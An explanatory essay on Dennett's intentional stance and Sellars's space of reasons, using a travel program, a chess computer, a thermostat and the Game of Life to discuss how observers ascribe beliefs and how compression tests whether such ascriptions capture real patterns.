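# The intentional stance and the space of reasons as ways of responding to apparent intelligence

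## What it means to treat a system as thinking

The intentional stance and the space of reasons are two ideas from twentieth-century philosophy about how to deal with something that appears to think. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires taking the "intentional stance". Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the previous generation, used "space of reasons" for the relations of justification that a state or claim has when it counts as knowledge. Robert Brandom later developed this idea into a detailed account of conversation. Both ideas bear on ascription, an observer's act of attributing a mental state, such as a belief, to a system, but they differ on what the observer is doing.

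Suppose a travel program recommends the 9.10 train. A traveller asks why, and the program replies that the 9.40 misses the connection. A station clerk watching the same screen wants to predict what the program will recommend next. She has never seen its code, but she can reason that it "believes" the 9.40 gets in too late and "wants" its users to catch the connection, so it will also recommend the 9.10 to the next person making the same journey. If the railway cancels the 9.10, she expects the program to suggest something earlier.

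The traveller instead asks whether the reason in the reply is a good one. He knows that the timetable changed on Sunday and that the connection now leaves 15 minutes later, so he types this in and expects the program either to withdraw its advice or to say what else is wrong with the 9.40.

Suppose the program recommends the 9.10 again anyway. The clerk learns that the program still "believes" the old timetable, or that its "beliefs" do not change when users type things, and she will allow for that in her next forecast. The traveller thinks the program should have changed its answer, and he would think so even if he had expected the repetition. The clerk is taking Dennett's intentional stance, one of three predictive strategies he describes, while the traveller is treating the reply as something that stands in Sellars's space of reasons. One person can do both within the same minute, and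 people often do both with each other.

### Aboutness, belief and desire

The program's reply is about the 9.40. Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality", and thoughts, sentences and maps have it too. The word has no special link with doing things on purpose. Intentionality is an odd relation because the thing a thought is about need not exist, whereas two things must both exist to be ten yards apart. A man on the platform can expect a 9.25 that the railway abolished years ago, and his expectation is still about the 9.25.

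Philosophers disagree over how thoughts come to be about things. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), pointed out that talk of what a thought is about has the same structure as talk of what a sentence means, and he took the talk about spoken sentences to be primary. On his view, people report silent thoughts in a vocabulary first used to describe what people say aloud.

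Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are ways of holding a content that a "that" clause can state. The clerk can believe, hope or doubt that the traveller will catch the connection, and the content is the same each time. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, describe such an attitude as a way of latching onto a content. They distinguish attitudes from abilities by noting that the content of an attitude can be true or false, while an ability cannot. A false belief is defective, but an unsatisfied desire may have nothing wrong with it.

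The clerk has to attribute both a "belief" and a "goal" to the program to forecast what it will recommend. She can't predict the recommendation just from the "belief" that the 9.40 misses the connection, because a program built to keep travellers in the station's shops might have the same "belief" and recommend the 9.40.

Philosophers call explaining and predicting conduct in these terms folk psychology, and everyone picks it up without lessons. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, begins with a list of its practitioners, among them teachers, magistrates, novelists, non-commissioned officers, lovers and enemies, who can all settle everyday questions about a person's wits and character well enough. He compares them to people who can find their way around their own parish but could not draw a map of it. They also change minds, "by criticism, example, teaching, punishment, bribery,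 mockery and persuasion". Ryle does not sort these methods, but the clerk and the traveller suggest a reason to do so, since only argument can be valid or invalid, even though mockery may also change what a person does.

### Regularities and norms

A regularity is a pattern in what happens, while a norm is a standard by which what happens can be right or wrong. If the 9.10 train leaves at 9.13 every morning for a month, a passenger who wants to predict when it will leave starts going by 9.13. An inspector still goes by the printed time and records that the train was late on thirty mornings. A forecast has to change when it disagrees with the facts, but when conduct disagrees with a norm, the fault is ordinarily in the conduct. Someone may still argue that the norm was a bad one.

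Sellars insisted that calling a regularity a rule does not make it a norm. If following a rule meant only exhibiting a uniformity, lightning and thunder would be following one. A person who follows a rule acts partly because she knows or believes that the circumstances are of a certain kind, whereas thunder occurs without any knowledge or belief about the circumstances.

Ryle makes a similar distinction about intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, and a circus seal may perform its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls either of them intelligent for that. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them", he writes. In an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he compared the seal with an army recruit. Sergeants drill the recruit to march and slope arms much as a trainer drills the seal. But they teach him shooting and map-reading, and he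 learns what mistakes are, how to correct them, and so how to judge his own performance. A leaflet that says "take the 9.10" satisfies the criteria for good travel advice until the timetable changes. Whether the travel program is doing any better than the leaflet depends a good deal on how it responds to the traveller's correction.

### Ryle on intelligent action

Ryle was attacking a picture of the mind that he traced mainly to Descartes and called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". On this picture, each person has a public body and a private mind, and an act is intelligent because a hidden mental event caused it. Anyone who calls the act clever is therefore reporting the hidden event. Ryle thought this was a category mistake, an error about what sort of thing a word stands for. A visitor to Oxford makes the same kind of mistake if he sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then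 asks where the University is. The University is the way those things are organised. Ryle also remarks in the lecture that a tidy room need not contain an extra piece of furniture. Similarly, the intelligence of an act is the way someone performs it.

His best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning precedes it. Planning can also be done well or badly, so it would need earlier intelligent planning, which would need more, and no intelligent act could ever begin. He also imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim she can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays stupidly, because he cannot apply them. He argues further that if intelligence lay in hidden events, no onlooker could ever have told clever people from stupid ones, yet people did so perfectly well before anyone proposed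 the theory.

Ryle opposed the view that Bengson and Moffett call intellectualism, which holds that intelligence and skill rest at least partly on propositional attitudes. This view is easier to defend than Ryle made it look. Some people recite "righty, tighty; lefty, loosey" before they turn a bolt, and it is natural to say that the thought makes the turning intelligent. The regress also depends on the premise that a thought can make an action intelligent only if the thought is itself an exercise of intelligence. An intellectualist can deny this. Perhaps the right thought sometimes just comes to mind, which is not something anyone does well or badly. This reply has some force against the regress, but to meet the separate point about evidence, an intellectualist has to explain how onlookers can reasonably infer the hidden thoughts from what they see.

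Ryle proposes that calling an act intelligent means making testable claims that explain and predict. A clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but the clown does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, and where the children can see him. His skill is a disposition, a standing readiness to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, so it is not an event, public or secret. A camera cannot record the skill separately from the tumble, but only because a disposition is not the sort of thing that can be photographed. Similarly, a parrot might make a remark that would be witty from a humorist, but nobody would credit the parrot with a sense of humour.

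For the travel program, this means looking beyond the one recommendation to see whether the program still recommends the 9.10 to somebody who has no connection to catch, and whether it ever detects its own mistakes.

Many readers have taken Ryle's view for behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* records that reputation. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett gives a more sympathetic reading, using a bank balance as an example. A bank statement expresses what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour payments up to a certain amount or issue notes from a machine. It does not describe a container inside the bank with the customer's name on it, and a financial genius could understand all of it without knowing how the bank keeps track. Minds are far less tidy than bank balances, and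 Dennett thinks Ryle was right not to try to define vanity or wit in terms of stimulus and response. Dennett, whose dissertation Ryle supervised, calls himself a Rylean, but he complains that Ryle took it on faith that discoveries about the brain would shed little light on the questions that interested him.

Sellars kept less of Ryle's view. He suspected that the dispositional account is circular, because when people try to explain what makes a piece of non-habitual behaviour intelligent, they seem to fall back on the notion of thinking. He therefore told a story in which our "Rylean ancestors" can talk about public objects and about what one another's words mean, but have no concept of an inner thought. A genius named Jones notices that his fellows behave intelligently even when they are silent, and he proposes that a sort of inner speech, modelled on speech aloud, causes what they do. Thoughts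 enter the language as the posits of a theory, and they are "in" people as molecular impacts are in a gas.

Willem deVries, in *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, credits the story with inspiring the "theory theory", a research programme in cognitive science which holds that children acquire folk psychology as something like a theory of other people. He also reports the objections that the ancestors it describes are too implausible to take seriously and that the description of them is incoherent. He says Sellars needed only a coherent alternative to the view that each person gets the concept of thought by looking inward. That would answer the charge of implausibility but not the charge of incoherence.

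So Sellars does bring back inner causes, and he and Dennett accept only part of Ryle's view. All three hold that people apply the vocabulary of intelligence on the basis of what others publicly do and say, and can apply it correctly without first finding a hidden cause. The clerk and the traveller can therefore both start work without examining the program.

### Three kinds of guidance

A concept is action-guiding when applying it gives someone a reason to act one way rather than another. Judging that a mushroom is poisonous gives someone a reason not to eat it, while judging that it is four centimetres tall does not by itself give them a reason to do anything. "Intelligent" seems closer to "poisonous", but it might guide people's actions in several quite different matters, and an argument that it does so in one may not apply to another.

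The clerk wants to predict what the program will do. If it is intelligent in the relevant sense, she has a reason to work out its next recommendation from what it "believes" and "wants" rather than from its code. The traveller wants to know how to converse with the program and how far to rely on it, including whether it is worth asking for a reason or correcting the timetable, and whether to board the 9.10 on its recommendation. Neither of them has yet asked what they owe the program, such as whether it would be wrong to feed it a false timetable for fun or to delete it.

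In ordinary life, some of these kinds of guidance can apply without the others. A detective may predict a swindler's next move from his beliefs and desires, and talk with him for hours, without relying on anything he says. Parents owe a newborn a great deal, though they cannot ask it for its reasons.

Treating the program as thinking may not settle whether it really thinks. A driver who pleads with a cold engine treats the car as a listener, which it is not. Visitors make the opposite mistake when they talk over a paralysed patient who is following every word. Descartes was confident that conversation would expose any machine. In a passage that Dennett quotes in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Descartes allows that a machine might utter words when touched, but denies that it could ever adapt its phrases to the sense of what people say to it. The traveller's correction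 is an informal check for that ability, and Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to convince judges that it is human, is a more formal one.

Suppose the program passes. When the traveller tells it about the new timetable, it withdraws its advice and recommends the 9.40. A follower of Ryle will want to know what else it can do, and may hold that once we know enough about that, there is nothing more to find out. Someone else will say that a program could give the right reply every time and have no thoughts. If this program were like that, the clerk's forecasts would still come true and the traveller would still get good advice, but the program would not believe anything about the 9.40.

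## The intentional stance as a method of prediction

The station clerk forecast the travel program's advice without seeing its code. Dennett described the method behind such forecasts in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where his main example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. She can do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances. They differ in what she has to know and what she has to assume.

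### Three stances towards a chess computer

In the physical stance, the opponent predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the effects of each input through the whole machine until it printed a reply. Dennett thinks this would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for any person to calculate. Simple things take much less calculation, such as predicting that a branch will snap under the snow. With computers, people mostly use the physical stance after a breakdown with an obvious cause, such as flood water in the cabinet. It is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown, because people using the other two assume that there won't be one.

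In the design stance, the observer ignores the machine's materials and assumes that each part does its job. If she has a copy of the program, she can follow its instructions by hand to work out the machine's reply. People make most predictions about household objects this way. Anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett extends the stance to living things, since a gardener can predict that pruning will thicken a shrub without knowing any chemistry. But the observer has to learn the design, and her predictions fail when something breaks. If someone has pumped the alarm clock full of liquid helium, as Dennett remarks in *True Believers* (1981), she has to go back to physics.

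By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to play it. This is the intentional stance. It takes little effort, since the opponent needs only the rules, the position and some idea of the machine's goals and information. But she must assume that the machine is well designed as well as in working order, so a machine with nothing broken can still surprise her with a blunder. Her prediction may also fail because several moves are equally good, or because the machine plays better than she does and finds a move she missed.

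Dennett regards the choice between stances as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays chess against a computer, the design stance when she rewrites its program and the physical stance when she repairs it. Somebody who disapproves of crediting machines with beliefs can always refuse to take the intentional stance towards the computer "and accept its checkmates".

### The recipe and one chess move

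In *True Believers*, Dennett describes the intentional stance as a step-by-step method. The observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire, on the same grounds. Finally, she predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

Suppose the computer is playing White. Its king is on g1, behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and its rook is on e1. The opponent's king is on g8, behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and her knight is on b1. It is White's turn, and White has nineteen legal moves.

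The opponent treats the machine as a rational player, which ought to believe that the pieces are where they are and see what follows. The rook can take the knight without loss. It can also give checkmate by moving to e8, because no black piece could capture it there or block its attack, and the black king's own pawns would prevent the king from escaping. A chess player ought to want to win pieces, but it ought to want checkmate more. So the opponent predicts, without reading the program, that the machine will choose the rook move to e8 from its nineteen possible moves.

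Few chess positions allow us to predict a single move with confidence. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them, so the intentional stance shortens the list without always reducing it to one. It has the same strengths and weaknesses outside chess. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but someone who knows him may be very confident that he won't buy utilities today.

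A chess position contains all the information a chess computer needs, but people get their beliefs from many sources. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe to a person belief in all the truths that are relevant to his interests and that his experience has made available to him. This is why people are sceptical when a man who watched someone load a gun says he didn't know it was loaded. The rule ascribes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a drinker who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that the stool is about a yard away.

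To attribute desires, the observer starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the person thinks will help him get them. Speech lets the observer attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could work out from a diner's behaviour alone that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Dennett suspects that speech also makes desires look more exact than they were, since a diner often has to order something more specific than he had in mind.

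### Why the observer assumes rationality

The opponent assumed that the computer was rational in order to predict its move, rather than discovering this first. If she had ascribed to it the belief that a rook on e8 gives checkmate and the desire to give checkmate, but had left open whether it would put the two together, she would have had no reason to expect any one of the nineteen moves more than another. Dennett argues that ascribing beliefs to something does not help an observer predict its behavior at all unless she also supposes that it believes most of what follows from them.

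Dennett makes the same point about a mouse that can see a cat waiting on its left and some cheese on its right. Everyone expects it to go right. In predicting this, they ascribe to the mouse the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. They also assume that the mouse can draw the conclusion from these beliefs. An observer can make the same prediction whether she credits the mouse with a logical belief or just with a habit of inferring one thing from another, so Dennett does not have to picture the mouse reciting logic.

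However much behaviour an observer watches, she still has to assume something about what the person believes or wants. If a man is standing under a tree, she can infer that he believes it is raining only if she assumes that he wants to stay dry, and she can infer that he wants to stay dry only if she assumes that he believes the tree will shelter him. If she asks him, she has to assume that he wants to tell the truth. Dennett gets out of this circle by supposing that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

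B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist psychologist, hoped to do without such ascriptions by finding laws that connect stimuli directly to bodily movements. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If the law were about movements, the mouse would still take four steps after the bar was moved an inch further away, and would jab its nose into the air. If we instead assume that the mouse wants food and believes the bar will deliver it, we expect a fifth step. According to Dennett, Skinner's laws seemed to work because his boxes left the animal only one sensible thing to do.

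The assumption of rationality still needs a justification in each case. For the chess computer, this is the programmers' skill, and for animals Dennett relies on natural selection. He thinks a traveller could predict the creatures of a distant planet in this way, however strange, if she had reason to believe that natural selection had shaped them and could tell what helped and harmed them. She would assume that they were rational before ascribing any particular beliefs to them. Her predictions could turn out to be wrong, so the assumption is open to a kind of test and is worth keeping only if the predictions come true.

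The intentional stance does not explain why anything is rational. Dennett would bet that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians, asked what seven times five is, would say thirty-five. He would make a similar bet about mathematicians from Mars, so we cannot learn much about human brains from the prediction. When a scientist says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another, Dennett says the scientist is taking out a loan of intelligence, because something has to understand the message. The scientist repays the loan by describing a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything.

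### When a prediction fails

Suppose the computer takes the knight instead of giving checkmate. Its opponent should first suspect that it had different information or goals than she assumed. She may have mistyped the position, putting the black pawn on h6 instead of h7. The king could then escape to h7, so the check would not be mate and taking the free knight would be sensible. Or the computer's owner may have set it to give beginners a longer game. Dennett thinks people treat one another the same way. When someone does something odd, they suppose that he didn't hear or doesn't know English before they question his rationality.

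If the machine takes every loose piece in game after game, the observer will do better to predict that it captures whenever it can. This is a rough prediction from the design stance, and it no longer depends on what would be a good move. Dennett says that people occasionally change their attitude to one another in this way, as when an asylum attendant manages a compulsively contrary patient by manipulating him. These cases are extreme. Each flaw the observer has to allow for makes the intentional stance more cumbersome, until eventually she gives it up.

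Revising the ascriptions can become a way of never being wrong. Dennett imagines somebody who says that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern stays put, but everyone knew it would, and the speaker chose the belief and desire to fit, so they don't help anyone predict what it will do. The typing slip is a better explanation because it leads to a further prediction. If the opponent really put the pawn on h6, the machine will reject her move as illegal when she next tries to advance the pawn from h7.

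A further difficulty is that what people say can conflict with what it would be rational for them to believe. A man once telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. If the biologist assumes that the caller was rational, he will doubt that the man could have believed rabbits were birds, but if he takes the caller at his word, he has to ascribe that very strange belief to him. Dennett held in 1971 that neither choice is stable in such cases.

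### The thermostat

The intentional stance is a little more useful for predicting a thermostat than for predicting the lectern. Someone who knows nothing about the thermostat's mechanism can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. In *True Believers*, Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires.

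He then says that even this credits the thermostat with too much, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could connect the same control mechanism to different parts to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we can say that the mechanism itself "believes" something is too high or too low and "wants" to correct it. Its state concerns the room's temperature only because somebody connected it to a sensor and a boiler there.

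Suppose an engineer gives a simple thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled up and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. She also lets it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each of its inner states now has more possible causes and effects. It would be very hard to put this device in charge of a water tank instead, because its eye and ear would register the change and its states would change too. Once enough has been added, there is in practice only one way to interpret the states, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

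He sees no "magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to the sophisticated one, or from there to human beings. He thinks the differences are of degree, but so great that understanding a thermostat tells one very little about how a person works inside. On this scale, the travel program ranks somewhere above the thermostat if it can take in a new timetable and change its advice. Whether anything on the scale really has the beliefs that observers ascribe to it is a separate dispute.

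### Stich's objection

The American philosopher Stephen Stich objects in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (early 1980s, reprinted 2011) that people are not nearly rational enough for the method. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that followed from its beliefs and never contradict itself. Stich describes an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. We might explain the mistake by saying that he miscalculated, or that he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. People give explanations like these every day, but neither could be true of an ideally rational agent.

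Stich also denies that people look first for missing information or unusual goals. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Psychologists explain wrong answers to reasoning puzzles in the same way. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich says their experiments have produced much that would appal Aristotle, who thought of man as the rational animal. If only ideally rational agents could have beliefs, it would make no sense to describe these results as discoveries about how people form mistaken beliefs.

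Stich also does not think that evolution can guarantee enough rationality. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid everything that looks like it, although most of its resulting beliefs will be false. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, even when they are false. This is a good objection to Dennett's 1971 remark that natural selection grounds the assumption of optimal design. In a later paper on the evolution of misbelief, McKay and Dennett treat the claim that true beliefs are adaptive as only a "default presumption" and try to explain the exceptions.

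On Stich's own account, we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would make us say "it is raining". This explains why only some errors puzzle us. Stich imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If Otto says he saw the light, remembered the instructions and was paying attention, but it just never occurred to him to order an evacuation, we look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making that mistake. Giving someone the wrong change doesn't puzzle us in this way, because we can easily imagine doing it ourselves.

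### How far Dennett can answer

Dennett replied to Stich in *Reply to Professor Stich* (1980) and *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). In the earlier reply, he argues against ascribing contradictory beliefs to anyone, because all the evidence for one belief is the best sort of evidence against the other. Stich answers that this holds only when the contradiction is obvious. We can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance, even if the right figure follows from his other beliefs.

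Dennett had already made a better case in 1971. He imagines a population of poor chess players whose games contain on average three illegal moves that neither side notices. We would say that they are playing chess and breaking its rules, not playing a different game that permits three illegal moves. Similarly, Dennett argues, people who miss the consequences of their beliefs are open to criticism and cannot defend themselves by citing a rule that excuses them.

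This helps Dennett with the lemonade stand example. To say that the boy is bad at sums, the customer has to know the right answer. She also assumes that he knows he is holding a quarter, believes he owes her change and wants to give her the right amount. She can see his one mistake in subtraction only because she treats him as rational about nearly everything else. Dennett also doesn't need the boy to believe everything that follows from his beliefs. In *True Believers*, he tells the observer to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards, and he requires only that the agent can reach the conclusions that matter in its present situation. In a passage from *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that people also rely on what they have learned about one another, but insists that this knowledge is "laid over" a framework of norms.

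So Dennett can keep rationality as an observer's starting assumption, but it doesn't settle what a person believes. The customer can work out by arithmetic that two cents are missing, but not whether the boy misremembered the price or subtracted badly, and these errors lead to different predictions about the next customer's change. To decide between them, she needs to know something about children or give him another sum. Dennett concedes that people predict such lapses from rough generalisations about human frailty. He also holds that when someone contradicts or deceives himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. This is plausible for some self-deceivers, but much less so for the boy, because a second sum would reveal his mistake.

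Stich's alternative works poorly for the chess computer. A weak player who predicts its moves by asking what she would do in its place will expect it to make her own mistakes. She does better by asking what the best move is, even though she may not be able to find it. Dennett's approach has the advantage here because the rules of chess define winning, which gives "the move it ought to make" a clear meaning.

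Stich doubts that the word "ought" has a clear meaning outside a few special cases. When a fly passes, it is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking out its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. An observer can predict the flick of the tongue equally well with any of these beliefs, so she cannot tell from a successful prediction which one to ascribe.

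## Whether beliefs are in the system or in the eye of the observer

If an observer can predict the frog's tongue equally well with any of three beliefs, she may wonder whether the frog has any of them. Perhaps beliefs are a fiction that observers read into things because it helps them predict. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches what he takes to be an emerging consensus that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable".

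Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of an object, but engineers use it to work out whether a bus will tip over. Two critics responded, Peter Smith finding it obvious that such points are useful fictions and Fred Dretske finding it obvious that they are real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies with the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. He thinks the worthwhile question is whether beliefs are more like centres of gravity or the lost sock centre.

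### The Martians who need only physics

In *True Believers*, Dennett considers an objection that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without ever ascribing a belief to anyone. They would know days in advance the ink marks on the tape that records the closing share prices. If people are believers only because observers need the intentional stance to predict them, then people are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

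Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But another broker could have placed the order with different fingers and a different voice, with the same effect on the market. The Martians could presumably calculate each of these alternatives and find that they all lead to the same result, but to say what the alternatives had in common, they would have to mention an order for 500 shares.

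He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. They hear her ask the caller whether he is bringing his boss home within the hour, and tell him to pick up wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the whole journey, including how the car slows at a junction and avoids a collision, so the human's success with so little information looks like magic to him.

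Dennett points out a flaw in this story. The Martian is competing with the human, so he already treats one human being as a believer. To fix this, Dennett suggests that the human might disguise himself as a Martian. He argues that anyone who makes theories and bets has to take the intentional stance towards himself and those he talks to. So the Martians have the concept of belief, but they could still fail to apply it to us.

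*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which tiny nickel spheres float on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres link up into snakes that swim about, pick up loose spheres and swim faster as they grow. Somewhat like the Martians, the physicists can explain all this with mechanics, electrodynamics and fluid dynamics, yet one of them joked that a snake had a bad temper and seemed to hunt. beim Graben concludes that being a cleverer observer doesn't stop anyone from taking the intentional stance. But a journalist who called the snake hungry also called its movements unpredictable, so the ascription was tempting but not much help. Dennett therefore needs a way to test whether an ascription picks out a pattern or is merely tempting.

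### Bars, noise and compression

Dennett proposes compression as the test. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black, to produce five black bars, and then added random noise. At 1 per cent noise the bars are sharp, at 25 per cent they are ragged, and at 50 per cent nobody can see them.

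A sender can transmit any frame by giving the colour of each dot. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. By this standard, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the plain list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

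At 1 per cent noise, the sender can describe the bars and then list about nine exceptions. Identifying each one takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. At 10 per cent noise there are about ninety exceptions, and this method no longer saves any bits over sending every dot, but better codes exist. Apart from the few bits that describe the bars, the best code for a known rate of random errors needs about 420 bits at 10 per cent noise, 730 at 25 per cent and the full 900 at 50 per cent. So the pattern fades gradually and is gone in the last frame, even though the same program printed it.

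The same arithmetic applies to the chess computer. Suppose it makes forty moves and has thirty legal options each time. Specifying one move out of thirty takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, so a plain list of the forty moves takes about 196 bits.

Now suppose its opponent uses the intentional stance. Before each move, she gives her favourite a probability of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the other 29. With the best code for her forecasts, a move to which she gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. This is about 0.74 bits when her favourite is right and 6.18 bits when it is wrong. If she is right 24 times out of 40, the total is

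24 × 0.74 + 16 × 6.18 ≈ 117 bits.

She has saved about 80 bits, but she must also state her method, including what she takes the machine to want and how to find a good move. The stance shortens her description only if the method takes fewer than 80 bits to state, which is about ten typed characters, so it probably would not help for a single game. But she has to state the method only once, and she saves about two bits on every move, so after a hundred such games she would have saved about 8,000 bits. If she had been right only nine times in forty, she would have needed about 198 bits, more than the plain list takes.

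This gives Dennett an answer to the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who on Dennett's reading would say that folk psychology succeeds because its users encourage one another. Astrologers also encourage one another, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns and never by betting on them.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. There are no hidden causes and no chance, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's future perfectly, as the Martians can predict ours.

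But people who watch the grid soon start talking about objects made of several cells. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four ticks, and an "eater" is a group that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. Mathematicians have proved that such objects could form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing computer of this kind would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

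Someone who didn't know what this was would see only flickering dots, but an observer who knew which streams of gliders stood for which chess moves could predict the next stream by looking for the best move. She might be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but she wouldn't have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

This example mixes two kinds of saving: the opponent at the chessboard saved bits, while the observer of the grid mostly saves work, since the rule and the starting position already determine the rest. A Martian with unlimited time would not care about saving work. But if he wanted to record only the chess moves, he could still notice the saving in bits, because the starting position takes trillions of bits to state and a good forecaster of chess moves takes far fewer. Dennett's reply to the Martians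 is therefore safer if it rests on the saving in bits.

The effort that prediction takes matters more in Dennett's dispute with Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to find a pattern in the brain that predicts behavior so well that people will stop talking about beliefs. Dennett agrees that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but he doubts that anyone could use it in practice, because it would take too much work.

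### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A program then compared two kinds of explanation for its movements. If the triangle is a "device", its next step depends only on its last step and on what is directly in front of it. If it is an "agent", it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a step on a shortest route there. The program starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to work out which fits better.

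When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of "agent" were more than 900 to 1. Orseau and colleagues give their scores as natural logarithms, which can be converted into bits. The triangle has four possible steps at each move, so a plain list of its steps takes two bits per step.

| What the triangle did | Plain list | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
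| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

The second row shows that an agent can make many mistakes and still be easier to describe as an agent. In the third row, both explanations are longer than the plain list, so by Dennett's test neither captures a pattern. The program still gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, because agent and device were its only options.

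The result also depends on which kinds of agent the program tests. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing its movement took 93 bits if it was treated as a device, 133 if it was treated as an agent with one fixed goal, and only 44 if it was treated as an agent that could change its goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the answer a subjective probability that reflects what the observer already knows.

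In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal way to pursue some goal, given some beliefs about the world. An observer who may ascribe any beliefs and goals she likes can therefore treat a lectern or a clock as a rational agent. She need only ascribe to it the belief that it cannot succeed unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues regard the theorem as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents even in principle.

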